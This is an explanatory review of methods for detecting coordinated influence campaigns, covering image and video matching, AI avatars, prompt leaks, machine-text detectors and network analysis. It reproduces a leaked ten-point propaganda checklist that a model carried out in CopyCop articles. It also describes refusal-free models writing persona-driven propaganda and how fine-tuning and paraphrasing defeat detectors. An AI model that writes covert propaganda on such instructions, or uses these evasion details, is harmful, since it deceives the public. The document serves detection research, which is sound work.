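In *Exploiting the Right* (2022), Joshi and Buntain tried to characterise whole accounts by their pictures. They averaged the embeddings of all the pictures an account had posted and trained a model to predict political position from the average. They trained it on the accounts of 705 members of the US Congress, each scored on their voting record from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They then applied the model to accounts from Twitter's Iranian, Russian, Chinese and Venezuelan datasets.

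All four campaigns scored slightly conservative on average, between 0.075 and 0.108, compared with 0.052 for the politicians. A second model, which used only the proportions of eight broad types of image, gave higher averages of 0.140 to 0.244. Joshi and Buntain found the conservative lean surprising because earlier work had shown that Russian accounts were politically diverse in their text and news links.

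The slant may come partly from the method. The politicians' scores had a standard deviation of 0.31, while those of the campaign accounts had a standard deviation below 0.09 in the embedding model. A model given unfamiliar pictures often predicts something near the average of its training data, and that alone would put Venezuelan accounts in a narrow band around 0.05. The conservative image types also included demonstrations, landscapes and military scenes, which a campaign may post for reasons unrelated to American conservatism. The model is also limited as a detector because many real Americans are moderately conservative.

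Bastos used software to judge the 40,407 profile pictures obtainable from Twitter's archive on features such as gender, emotion, camera angle and whether the picture was "sensual". Some campaigns had a recognisable look. The Internet Research Agency's American accounts used joyful faces far more than its Russian accounts did, an Indonesian campaign used young men styled like Korean pop stars, and 77% of the profiles in a campaign aimed at Iranians had illustrations instead of photographs.

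In the model based on Google's software, these features explained less than 10% of the variance between accounts. The model explained over a quarter once Bastos added each account's claimed location, but location is a strong hint about whom a campaign targets, so much of the improvement has nothing to do with the picture. When Bastos compared whole campaigns instead of accounts, the pictures did not predict the source country to a statistically significant degree ($p=0.136$). Some of the features were also noisy. By Bastos's standard, only 65% of the pictures that Google's software labelled sensual were sensual.

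Bastos had no genuine accounts for comparison either. The results may help sort a fake profile into the right campaign, but they don't show that smiling selfies are more common among trolls than among other users. An operator with an image generator can also choose all these features separately for each account.

For a time, a generated profile picture helped identify suspicious accounts because so few people used one. Malkamäki and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures, which found that about 7,800 (0.052%) were artificial. The accounts with artificial pictures were used for spam and political amplification, among other purposes.

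### Reused videos and synthetic voices on TikTok

To match videos, a program can compare the hashes or embeddings of still frames taken at regular intervals, and compare the sound separately. Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) show why both may be necessary in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*. They studied 793,000 videos about the US election from August and September 2024, posted by 238,000 accounts. They found networks by linking accounts that used the same hashtags in the same order, promoted the same websites or posted at the same times. They kept the most central accounts in each network and only then examined the videos.

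The hashtag search for August found 68 accounts whose names all began with the name of a presidential candidate, whom the researchers call Candidate X. The accounts posted within five minutes of one another, and all their videos had the same "Team CandidateX" watermark. Many videos were exact copies. Others had the same pictures with slightly different sound, or the same sound with different pictures, so a program that required both to match would have missed them.

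In September, the same search found 68 accounts that instead posted split-screen videos, usually with political debate footage on the left and something unrelated, such as chocolate-making, on the right. They had cut one popular YouTube video into segments and paired each with different filler. The filler changes the hash of the whole frame, but a hash of the left half alone would still match. However, TikTok's Duet feature also puts another person's video on half the screen, so a search of half frames would connect many ordinary users who had commented on the same clip.

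More than a third of the August network's videos had synthetic voices. To compare the voices, Luceri and colleagues turned the sound of each video into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. They then used an algorithm to group similar spectrograms and found nine clusters. They listened to the videos and found that all those in a cluster had the same type of voice.

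The operators may have used several voices to avoid detection, or they may simply have tried the voices that their software offered. A shared voice is weak evidence of coordination if thousands of other people can choose it from the same menu. A custom voice that appears on forty supposedly unrelated accounts would be much stronger evidence. Spectrograms also reflect the words and any background music, and many of these videos had identical sound, so copied recordings may explain some of the grouping.

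Comparing the speech in the videos didn't work. Luceri and colleagues transcribed it automatically and linked accounts whose transcripts had similar embeddings, but even strict thresholds left a dense network of accounts because ordinary users reused the same clips from rallies and news programmes, including Beyoncé's appearance at a Kamala Harris event. On Telegram, by contrast, comparing posts by meaning had found most of the planted campaigns. An analyst could remove known clips from the audio before transcribing it, leaving only what each user had added.

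The study had no ground truth, so it can't measure precision or recall, and it doesn't identify who ran the networks. Some of the other groups it found seem to have had commercial aims. One sold merchandise for both parties, and another posted identical videos about the stock market.

### AI-made networks with unknown makers

More recent networks have generated the people on screen as well as the voice. The New York Times began tracking AI-made supporters of President Trump on TikTok in January 2026 and found at least 304 accounts, according to *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026), its article republished in The Star. Researchers at Purdue University found another dozen across TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, and an analyst at the security company Alethea found nine on YouTube.

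The avatars followed templates. A blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court each told viewers, "If you support Trump, you just made a friend." All three videos had the same caption, "I'm new here and love God, America,and Trump!!", including the missing space. At least 13 accounts had the same misspelt profile text. Some characters, including a woman in a purple top in a wheelchair, also appeared on several accounts.

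A perceptual hash would probably not connect the three women, and an image embedding might also connect them to any real fan who filmed friends at a match. The caption connects them immediately. Face-comparison software could link accounts that use the same character, but some accounts changed theirs. One account's avatar changed six times across 37 videos, with different hair and eye colours. Such changes are suspicious even without a second account for comparison, at least when the account claims to be one person.

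Nobody has established who made the avatars. Experts told the newspaper that they could come from a content farm, a foreign operation, an experiment or something else. TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts, found "zero indication of covert influence operations", and concluded that they were spammers seeking engagement. The company can see login and device data that outsiders can't, so its finding deserves some weight, but it hasn't identified who made the avatars either.

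In March 2026, DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* described a similar network of 26 channels in Russian and English, with almost two million subscribers. The channels mixed real news about the war in Ukraine with invented events, such as the complete destruction of the port of Mykolaiv. Synthetic voices narrated most of the videos, and five channels had AI-generated newsreaders.

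Copying also revealed this network. Near-identical videos appeared on different channels, often with the same thumbnail, and some videos on one channel carried another channel's branding. A perceptual hash could find those thumbnails as easily as it found the trolls' pictures from 2016. The channels also shared bold lettering and dramatic images, but these are much weaker evidence because ordinary YouTube channels use them to attract clicks.

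DFRLab does not name an operator or a state behind the channels. It describes the network as farming views. Advertisements ran on the videos, but DFRLab could not determine whether the channels received any of the money. Several channels switched from covering Armenia and Azerbaijan to covering Ukraine at about the same time, which DFRLab considers consistent with testing which subjects attract viewers. A propagandist might also switch subjects this way when a client's priorities change.

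*Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes another network, run by a video company whose "ghost creators" reached millions of viewers with nearly identical videos attacking Democrats. AI wrote the material and paid actors delivered it, so a detector of synthetic faces would find nothing, but comparing the scripts might link the videos immediately. Of these three networks, one belongs to a business, the makers of the other two are unknown, and no evidence ties any of them to a state. The shared template shows that the videos have a common source but doesn't identify it.

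Operators with image generators may still copy so much partly because new videos cost money. The co-founder of Doublespeed, a company that sells synthetic influencers, estimated in The Star's article that each avatar video costs $1 to $3. At $2 each, one new video a day for 304 accounts would cost about $600 a day, and using each video on ten accounts would reduce that to about $60. Text costs almost nothing to generate, so copying may persist longer in video. But these are also the networks that outsiders managed to find, and a network that made a new video for every post, with new captions and faces, would be much less likely to be found and reported.

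### AI images in ordinary political posts

Flagging every account that posts AI-generated pictures, instead of looking for matches, would also catch many ordinary people and openly identified politicians. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, estimated that about 12% of the images in posts about the US election between July and September 2024 were AI-generated, compared with 1.4% of the texts. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, examined 187,778 posts with images from the week of that election. Their detector flagged 7.9% of the images on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky. About half of the flagged images were harmless or had nothing to do with politics.

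These rates depend on the detectors' errors. In a check on 1,220 images, Livernoche and colleagues' detector was right about 99.2% of the real ones and 77.9% of the AI-made ones. If a share $q$ of all images gets flagged, the true share $p$ is

$$p=\frac{q-f}{r-f},$$

with recall $r=0.779$ and false positive rate $f=0.008$. For X this gives 9.2%, somewhat more than the detector flagged. For Bluesky it gives 1.8%, somewhat less, and more than a third of the images flagged there would be real. Chen and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o whether each image was AI-generated. It achieved an F1 of 0.96 on a test set that was half AI-made, but the fakes there came mostly from two image generators and a collection of artificial faces. Detectors that work on one generator can fail on others, as *ASAP* (2026) points out, so 12% is a rough figure.

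Even a perfect detector of AI images would do poorly at identifying campaign accounts. Suppose each of the 100,000 accounts in the wind farm example posts one picture, and the picture is AI-made for 80% of the 200 campaign accounts and 9% of the others. The detector would flag 160 campaign accounts and 8,982 organic ones, so its precision would be under 2%.

Organic users post AI images at very different rates, which limits what a detector can gain from looking at more pictures from each account. Chen and colleagues found that about 10% of the people who shared AI-generated images accounted for 80% of such images. If a detector measured how many of an account's pictures were AI-generated, these heavy sharers would look much like campaign accounts. The errors would also fall unevenly across the political spectrum, since in the Canadian data 9.2% of the images from right-leaning accounts were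 flagged as AI-generated, compared with 3.9% of those from left-leaning accounts.

Undisclosed use of AI isn't much better as a sign of a covert campaign. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber studied the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 candidates for American office in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026). AI-generated material increased significantly between 2023 and 2025, and candidates often didn't disclose that they had used it. They also cite an estimate that advertisers have spent nearly $80 million broadcasting AI-made political ads in the 2026 election cycle. An undisclosed AI picture of the mayor taking a bribe could therefore come from the campaign against the wind farm, an angry resident, or the mayor's opponent at the next election.

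## Reading the traces left by the model and its instructions

When a language model writes a campaign's posts instead of hired staff, the staff's writing habits disappear, but new patterns can replace them. One set of instructions may shape every article. The model's writing has recurring stylistic features, and an invented persona may keep the same attitude for months. Occasionally, part of the prompt ends up in the published text. Some of these traces can link accounts to a common operator, but others show only that somebody used AI, which many organic accounts also do.

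### Bots that posted their own refusals

Prompt leaks exposed the fox8 botnet in 2023. A prompt leak occurs when instructions to a model, or the model's remarks about them, are left in published text by mistake. When a request broke OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT usually returned a stock apology containing the words "as an AI language model", and the bots tweeted it. For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for that phrase from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts.

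Most of these accounts probably weren't bots. The researchers checked 100 by hand and judged that 76 belonged to people who were posting or retweeting ChatGPT's answers. They noticed that some of the others kept linking to the same three suspicious news sites. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 had linked to at least one of the sites, and these became the fox8 dataset. The phrase alone would have had a precision of about 24% for bots of any kind, so identifying the botnet depended largely on the shared links. The search also missed any member of the botnet that never posted the phrase.

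The 1,205 self-revealing tweets came from a biased sample of the operator's prompts. About 81% resulted from requests for harmful or hateful content, and 12% from requests the model couldn't carry out, such as looking up a tweet. But harmless requests seldom produce refusals, so Yang and Menczer warn against concluding that most of the prompts asked for abuse.

They expected later operators to filter out such phrases, which takes only a simple keyword search. An operator can also use a model modified not to refuse requests. The CopyCop network reportedly did this, but its articles still contained another kind of leak.

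### One set of instructions on 84 websites

CopyCop is a network of sites that pose as news outlets. It belongs to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that spreads invented or slanted stories. VIGINUM, the French state agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and Insikt Group, a threat research team at Recorded Future, published reports on it in 2025. *Propaganda Forensics*, by Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, compares 2,646 French articles from 84 CopyCop sites with 2,385 articles that the newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France supplied, on similar subjects and from the same twelve months.

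The researchers had a language model search the CopyCop articles for leaks. It flagged 238 articles, or 9%, on 50 of the 84 sites. Of these, 115 included remarks about the task, for instance that the original article did not mention President Macron. Another 81, mainly on one site, adopted a persona, such as an expert with over 30 years of experience. The other 42 contained stray English, as in "Toutef however", where the French "toutefois" is cut off and followed by its English translation.

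Some of these flags are weak evidence. One of the English phrases is an invitation to subscribe to the latest posts by email, which is standard text on many blogs and may have come from the site's software. The researchers didn't compare the flags with human judgements or report a similar search of the newspaper articles, so the 9% is approximate.

One leak leaves little room for doubt. An article about Ghislaine Maxwell, the associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, opened with a ten-point checklist and the model's account of how it had followed each point:

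1. Extract the article.
2. Rewrite it in French.
3. Make it different but keep its essence and characters.
4. Don't mention other media.
5. Condemn Macron.
6. Condemn President Zelensky.
7. Condemn Ukraine's military leadership.
8. Focus on France's economic problems, if the original mentions them.
9. Write positively about Vladimir Putin.
10. Don't write about people whom the original doesn't mention.

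The last point conflicts with several others, but the model's output listed all of them as fulfilled except the eighth, which it marked as not applicable. The article was about Maxwell, but as instructed it also criticised Zelensky and Ukraine's military reforms and praised Putin's clear-sightedness. Apparently nobody read it before publication, which fits either the bored employee whom Schoch and colleagues describe or a fully automated system.

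The St Petersburg briefs gave writers a new "main idea" for each event, but this list could apply to any news story. The list would leave a trace that rewording doesn't remove, because the same few politicians would appear in stories that have nothing to do with them. For example, another CopyCop article blamed Macron's government for ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles. An analyst could search for sites that keep bringing up the same targets in unrelated stories, much as Alizadeh and colleagues found trolls naming Hillary Clinton alongside local news. The method would need testing on organic partisan blogs, because some of them also blame the president for unrelated problems.

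### Propaganda or AI?

Icard and colleagues tried to connect the checklist with measurable features of the whole collection.

| Measure | CopyCop | Newspapers | Related instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles sharing over half their sentences with another | Nearly 10% | 2.5% | Rewrite an existing article |
| Average share of sentences with a quotation | 0.11 | 0.32 | Don't mention other media |
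| Objectivity score | 0.55 | 0.74 | Condemn Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military leaders |

The objectivity score is roughly the number of factual markers, such as names, dates and figures, divided by the total number of factual and subjective markers. Subjective markers include first-person pronouns and certain vague or evaluative words. CopyCop scored lower on 19 of the 20 topics the researchers compared, so its choice of topics doesn't explain the difference.

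The two collections differ in purpose as well as authorship, as the researchers acknowledge, and purpose might explain the contrast between them. Propaganda may quote few people and express strong opinions whoever writes it. In an earlier collection of propaganda that VIGINUM identified in 2023, annotators found adequate sources in 35% of articles, compared with 80% in mainstream news. The checklist shows that the operator asked for some of the bias, but an operator could give the same list to a hired writer. The checklist is also only loosely connected to the quotation score, because an article can quote a minister without mentioning another news outlet. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need propaganda that people wrote from the same sources and instructions.

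Hired trolls also copied text, so shared sentences are not specific to AI either. The 50% cut-off would find about 10% of the CopyCop articles and wrongly flag 2.5% of the newspaper ones, so it isn't much use for judging a single article.

Leaks are more useful when an analyst judges whole sites. If each article has a probability $q$ of containing a leak, independently of the others, a site with $n$ articles contains at least one leak with probability

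$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q=0.09$ and 25 articles, the median for these sites, this gives a 91% chance that a site has at least one leak. Only 60% of the sites actually had leaks, partly because the leaks were concentrated on certain sites. Even so, flags on 9% of the articles were enough to draw attention to more than half of the network.

### Identifying the model by rewriting

Insikt Group had attributed the articles to models of Meta's Llama 3 family that the operators ran themselves, including two versions without refusals. Icard and colleagues tested this with a method called RAIDAR, which assumes that a language model changes AI-written text less than human text when asked to rewrite it. They had seven models rewrite every article in response to seven different prompts, and scored the similarity of each rewrite $t_2$ to its original $t_1$:

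$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\text{lev}(t_1,t_2)}{\max(|t_1|,|t_2|)}$$

Here $\text{lev}$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, and $|t|$ is the length of text $t$ in characters. Turning "The fish are gone" into "The fish have gone" takes two changes, and the longer sentence has 18 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 2/18, or 0.89.

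All three Llama models changed the CopyCop articles less than the newspaper articles, which is consistent with Insikt's attribution. But Mistral and a model based on it, which nobody had suspected, did the same, and the gap was largest for Mistral. Gemma changed the CopyCop articles more than the newspaper articles, and Qwen showed no significant difference. The researchers conclude that Llama 3 was probably involved, and perhaps Mistral models as well.

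That is a cautious reading, but the comparison with newspapers is a problem here too. Some models may make fewer changes to short, plain articles with few quotations, whoever wrote them. The difference between the collections was also small. It explained about 2% of the variation in similarity left over from other effects, although with about 5,000 articles it was far too consistent to be chance. Even if investigators could identify the model with certainty, they would learn little about the operator, because anyone can download Llama 3.

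### Personas that stay in character

Campaign accounts need personalities as well as articles. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested how well models small enough to run on a good home computer could maintain a personality. He wrote eight political personas, each with an ideology, a communication style, a tone and a stance. One was far right, aggressive and sarcastic, and was instructed to disagree. Four models used each persona to reply to 180 discussions from a Reddit debating forum, once answering the original post and once arguing with a successful reply to it. The models wrote 11,520 replies and never refused. Another language model scored how well each reply fitted its persona, from 1 to 5, and the four models' averages ranged from 3.9 to 4.4.

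The persona shaped the replies more than the model did. When arguing with another user, the aggressive far-right persona scored 4.5 or 4.6 for ideology with every model, out of a maximum of 4.6, while an empathetic, sarcastic right-wing persona scored between 3.2 and 3.9. Differences between models explained at most about 5% of the variation in persona and ideology scores. This is partly due to the experiment's design, since the prompts specified different personas and gave every model the same descriptions. The model had more effect on surface features of the text, explaining 38% to 47% of the variation in how often replies came close to the requested length.

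If an operator switches models but keeps the personas, a detector that relies on attitude may keep working when one that relies on length fails. Olejnik also proposes "excessive consistency" as a sign of automation. The ideology scores varied little across topics, with a standard deviation typically about 6% of the mean.

He didn't test the proposal against organic users, so these results don't show whether 6% is excessive. A retired fisherman who hates the wind farm may bring the same anger to every subject for years. Scores near the top of a scale also have little room to vary. The judging model was also given the persona's description, whereas an analyst would have to infer it from the account's posts. A fair test would score many comments by each of several hundred real partisans in the same way.

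Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, did compare models with organic users, though on style instead of consistency. They had nine open models imitate real people on X, Bluesky and Reddit in one-sentence replies, based on a description drawn from each person's earlier replies. A classifier trained on such replies distinguished the imitations from human replies at least 85% of the time. After the researchers tried several ways to make the models more realistic, the classifier was still right 70% to 80% of the time. Toxicity and emotional tone were among the main differences. Persona descriptions, which a campaign would probably use, didn't make the replies more realistic.

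### How detectors recognise machine-written text

Pagan and colleagues used a supervised classifier trained on examples labelled "human" and "machine". It may fail on text from a model, or text of a type, that was missing from its training.

Other detectors measure how predictable the text is. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and tends to choose likely ones when it writes. People choose unlikely words more often. For a text of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the usual measure is perplexity:

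$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

If every token has a probability of 0.5, perplexity is 2. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. Short posts are harder to judge because one unlikely token affects their perplexity more. If one token's probability drops to 0.01, perplexity rises to 5.3 in a four-token text but only to 2.1 in a hundred-token text. A single odd name can therefore make a short AI-written post look human.

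A detector ideally needs the probabilities from the model that wrote the text, but a campaign is unlikely to share them. Binoculars avoids this problem by comparing the predictions of two freely available models. DetectGPT instead makes small changes to the text and checks how much less probable it becomes. The drop tends to be larger for machine-written text, because the model had already chosen likely wording. RAIDAR's rewriting test needs no probabilities.

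A company that runs a model can watermark its text by making the model favour certain words in a secret pattern, which a detector can later look for. Watermarking could be reliable for text from a cooperating company, but an operator who runs a downloaded model can leave the watermark out.

### Short, multilingual and edited posts

Such detectors can do badly on real tweets, as the fox8 study showed. Yang and Menczer scored each account by averaging the results of OpenAI's own text detector over its tweets. On their balanced set of bots and humans, the best threshold gave an F1 of 0.84. On 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, the same threshold flagged 815. The researchers read the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted only one or two very short tweets, and even "thank you" and "amen" scored above the threshold. GPTZero, a commercial detector,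 made the opposite mistake, giving scores near zero even to tweets that contained ChatGPT's refusals.

Both detectors and models have improved since 2023. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated 505,159 tweets for *When Detection Fails*, on eleven divisive subjects including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. Some came from standard models and others from versions fine-tuned (trained further) on ordinary tweets. The table gives the accuracy of the two automatic methods on equal numbers of human and AI tweets, and the average accuracy of the study's readers.

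| Who or what judged the tweets | Standard GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on tweets from the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

Much of the success in detecting the standard model's posts came from obvious stylistic patterns. The model used so many emojis that counting them would have given a ROC-AUC of about 0.96, compared with about 0.53 after fine-tuning. Antonakaki and Ioannidis likewise found that the posts in their Telegram simulation were recognisable by style, but we can infer little from such differences about a model that an operator has adapted to the platform.

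The 71.6% is also more than an analyst could expect in practice, because reaching it requires labelled posts from the operator's private model. Classifiers trained on tweets from standard models were right only 50% to 56% of the time on tweets from fine-tuned ones. Dawkins and colleagues did not even try to evade detection beyond making the tweets sound natural.

Detectors make more errors in other languages. Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond speculation*, combined two detectors and tested them on social media posts in 22 languages. The combination detected 50% of the machine-written posts, with a false positive rate of 1.1%. They had to restrict one of the detectors in Arabic, German, Italian and Russian because it wrongly flagged more than 10% of human texts.

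Macko and colleagues then applied the combination to posts that professional fact-checkers had examined. It flagged 0.93% of those from 2021 and 1.85% of those from 2023. They assume that at least 93% of the flagged posts were machine-written, but they measured that precision on collections where about half or more of the texts were machine-written. ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021, so most of that year's flags were probably false alarms or machine translations. If the same 0.93% were false alarms in 2023, only about half of the flagged posts came from a language model. The detector also misses half of the posts that language models write, so the true share would still be about 1.9%. A detector can therefore give a reasonable estimate for a large collection even if its flags are too unreliable to justify accusing any one account.

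The best recent detectors do very well on longer texts of a familiar kind. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve detectors in eight languages on news, web pages, fiction and other material, though not on social media posts. At a threshold meant to allow 1% false positives, the best classifiers had an F1 of 0.995, averaged over human and machine text. When other programs had paraphrased the text, the score fell to 0.64. A detector that labelled every text human would have scored 0.33.

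Wu and colleagues also tested whether the detectors could separate three groups: human text, AI text, and human text that a model had polished, expanded or shortened. The best classifier's F1 was about 0.97 for texts of 512 tokens but only 0.66 for those of 64. The wind farm message from the start is even shorter, at 18 words. It is too short for Pangram's detector, which Gueorguieva and colleagues used on American candidates' texts and which requires at least 70 tokens.

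### What readers notice

Analysts can't reliably settle doubtful cases by reading the posts, because people do little better than chance at telling AI writing from human writing. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, showed 2,340 people in Britain a mixture of human and AI-written material. It included openings of news articles, account biographies, tweets and replies about a politician accused of misusing campaign funds or a false change to the voting date. For nine of the 13 models, participants labelled the AI items human more than half the time. Llama 3 did best, at 62%, and most models were most convincing in the tweets or the replies. Participants saw 15 items of each kind from the same model, so they could have noticed its habits. They easily recognised refusals,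 which supports searching for leaks.

These models date from 2019 to 2024, and newer ones are probably no easier to spot. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people rated whether news texts were written by a person or a machine. They gave human and machine texts nearly the same ratings, even when the machine texts came from models small enough to run on a home computer.

People also tend to assume that a person wrote what they read. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants recognised 67% of the human posts but only 43% of those that a model had altered. Posts that the model had been asked only to refine lightly were the hardest to recognise, at 39%. The posts weren't political, but many ordinary users also ask for light editing. If human reviewers label which accounts in a test set use AI, their labels may contain more errors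 than the detector's output.

### Why AI authorship doesn't show coordination

As with AI-generated pictures, what AI text reveals about an account depends on how much more often campaign accounts use AI than organic ones do:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{share of campaign accounts that use AI}}{\text{share of organic accounts that use AI}}$$

In the wind farm example, the odds that a random account belongs to the campaign are 200 to 99,800, or about 1 to 500. If every campaign account and 2.5% of organic accounts use AI, finding AI text multiplies the odds by 40, and the account has about a 7% chance of belonging to the campaign. If 9% of organic accounts use AI instead, the odds rise elevenfold, and the chance is about 2%.

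These shares are roughly realistic. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that models wrote about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024, and Pangram puts the share at 9% for medium-length posts on X in the spring of 2026. Both figures are for posts rather than accounts, and they come from different platforms, so comparing them doesn't show a trend. But Visokay and colleagues report that the share of web pages with AI text has been growing faster each year, and AI use becomes weaker evidence of a campaign as more ordinary people write with AI.

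Treating AI text as suspicious would also affect some groups more than others. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that challengers for American office published significantly more AI-generated material than incumbents, so challengers would come under suspicion more often. Dawkins and colleagues note that detectors may wrongly flag people with certain language skills more often, and that models help people write in a language they don't know well. In an immigrant community, a detector that treats AI text as suspicious could flag many sincere residents.

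Showing coordination takes more specific evidence than the use of AI. A resident who accidentally pastes "Here is a shorter version of your complaint" reveals only that a chatbot helped. An instruction to blame the mayor in every post would reveal an aim, but a single angry resident could have written it. Finding the same unusual list of instructions on forty accounts whose owners claimed to be strangers would be strong evidence that the accounts had a common source.

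## Combining content with timing, links and account records

Few operators accidentally post the same AI instructions from forty accounts, so an investigator who finds a group of accounts with similar posts usually needs other evidence that one operator controls them, such as shared links, matching logins or websites registered on the same day. Some of this evidence is public, but only the platform can see the logins, and only the company that runs a language model can see what its customers asked for.

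### Who can see which evidence

| Evidence | What it might look like in the wind farm campaign | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Links, hashtags and reposts | Thirty accounts share the same obscure article | Anyone the platform allows to collect public posts |
| Posting rhythm | The accounts go quiet on another country's holidays | The same people |
| Reactions from other users | The accounts keep posting whether or not anyone replies | The same people, but only until the accounts disappear |
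| Account history | All the accounts opened in one week, or wrote about football in another language until March | Partly public, though the platform may also keep deleted posts and old names |
| Web infrastructure | Three "local news" sites use the same advertising account | Anyone who knows where to look, unless the owner has hidden it |
| Logins and devices | Forty residents log in from one phone | The platform |
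| Prompts and outputs | One customer asks for forty complaints in forty voices | The company that runs the model |

Web infrastructure is useful when a campaign runs its own sites. Registries record when somebody registered a site's name and sometimes who did it. A page's code often contains the number of the site's advertising or visitor-counting account, and two sites with the same number probably have the same owner or contractor. A shared server is much weaker evidence, because hosting companies put thousands of unrelated sites on one machine.

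An AI company can tell, before any post appears, that one customer is writing the posts for all forty residents, and some companies have published cases they found this way. But the company usually can't see where the text ends up, and it has no records of what people write with downloaded models. The platform sees the accounts but not the prompts.

Two weak pieces of evidence can be strong together. In the wind farm example, the odds that a random account belongs to the campaign are about 1 to 500. Suppose a certain storyline is 20 times as common among campaign accounts as among organic ones, and a certain link is 30 times as common. The storyline alone raises the chance that an account belongs to the campaign to about 4%, and the link alone raises it to about 6%. If the two are independent, an account with both has odds of

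$$\frac{1}{500}\times 20\times 30=1.2,$$

or a chance of about 55%. Independence is a strong assumption, though. If a real residents' association emails its members an article, they may share the link and repeat its argument, so the second piece of evidence adds little to the first.

### Merging similarity networks

*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* tested this kind of combination on human-run Twitter campaigns from China, Cuba, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, Iran, Russia, and Venezuela. The researchers built five networks of accounts and merged them.

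1. For each account, list the posts it retweeted, the links it shared, the sequences of hashtags it used, and the users it retweeted within seconds of their posting. Each list is the basis of one network.
2. Give rare items more weight than popular ones, and connect accounts whose weighted lists have a high cosine similarity.
3. For the fifth network, compute embeddings of the accounts' own tweets, leaving out those under four words. Connect two accounts if any pair of their tweets from within a year of each other has a similarity of at least 0.7.
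4. Merge the networks by connecting two accounts if they are connected in any of the five.
5. Score each account by its eigenvector centrality and flag those above a threshold.

An account has high eigenvector centrality if it is connected to many accounts that also have high centrality. With $A_{ij}=1$ for connected accounts and 0 for others, the scores satisfy

$$x_i=\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j,$$

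where $\lambda$ is the largest number for which such scores exist.

Merging the networks helps because accounts in one campaign do different jobs. The table shows the share of campaign accounts that appeared in the text network, in whichever single network contained the most, and in the merged network.

| Campaigns from | Text | Best single network | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt and UAE | 81% | 89% (links) | 96% |
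| Cuba | 73% | 94% (retweets) | 97% |
| Iran | 64% | 64% (text) | 87% |
| Russia | 90% | 94% (links) | 97% |
| China | 32% | 77% (links) | 84% |
| Venezuela | 77% | 91% (links) | 96% |

These figures are upper limits on recall, because organic accounts appear in the networks too. For detection, the researchers first tried the older approach of keeping only the strongest connections in a single network. With the best settings, average ROC-AUC ranged from 0.52 for text to 0.72 for links. Using centrality in the merged network raised it to 0.83, with an F1 of 0.76.

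That improvement comes from both merging the networks and switching to centrality. The switch alone raised precision by 0.42 on average, with about the same recall. Merging didn't always beat the best single network for a given campaign, but it worked more consistently across campaigns. That consistency is useful because an analyst facing a new campaign doesn't know which network will be best.

The text network's score of 0.52 is hardly better than guessing, but that may be because its connections recorded how similar the matching tweets were, not how many there were. Two strangers who each wrote one similar tweet in a year could get as strong a connection as two trolls whose tweets matched every day. On Telegram, Antonakaki and Ioannidis counted matches and divided by the number of posts, and their search by meaning did far better.

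The merged result may also overstate how well the method detects campaign accounts. The Chinese campaign accounts had about 2,700 tweets each in the data, while the comparison users had about 46. An account with almost sixty times as many tweets has many more chances to match another account on something, and the reported scores ignore how strong each connection is. The researchers acknowledge that differences in activity could matter. A fairer test would use the same number of tweets from every account.

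Centrality can also miss a campaign entirely. If sixty members of a residents' association are all connected to one another, and the forty campaign accounts form a separate group, the association's members get all the centrality and every campaign account scores zero. An analyst can avoid this by scoring each group separately.

How the signals are combined matters as much as how many there are. Suppose three independent detectors each find half of the 200 wind farm accounts and wrongly flag 1% of the 99,800 organic ones. Counting every account flagged by any detector gives 175 campaign accounts and 2,964 organic ones, a precision of about 6%. Requiring at least two detectors to agree gives 100 campaign accounts and about 30 organic ones, a precision of 77%. The merged network connects accounts that match on any one signal, so it depends on the centrality threshold to remove the false alarms.

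The researchers got better results by training a classifier on labelled accounts, with each account's position in the merged network represented as 128 numbers. The classifier reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.94 and a precision of 0.96. But the researchers split the accounts at random, so accounts from the same campaigns were in both the training and test sets. In a harder test, they trained on earlier years and predicted which accounts would join a campaign later. Precision was nearly perfect, and F1 passed 0.70 once the training data reached 2017.

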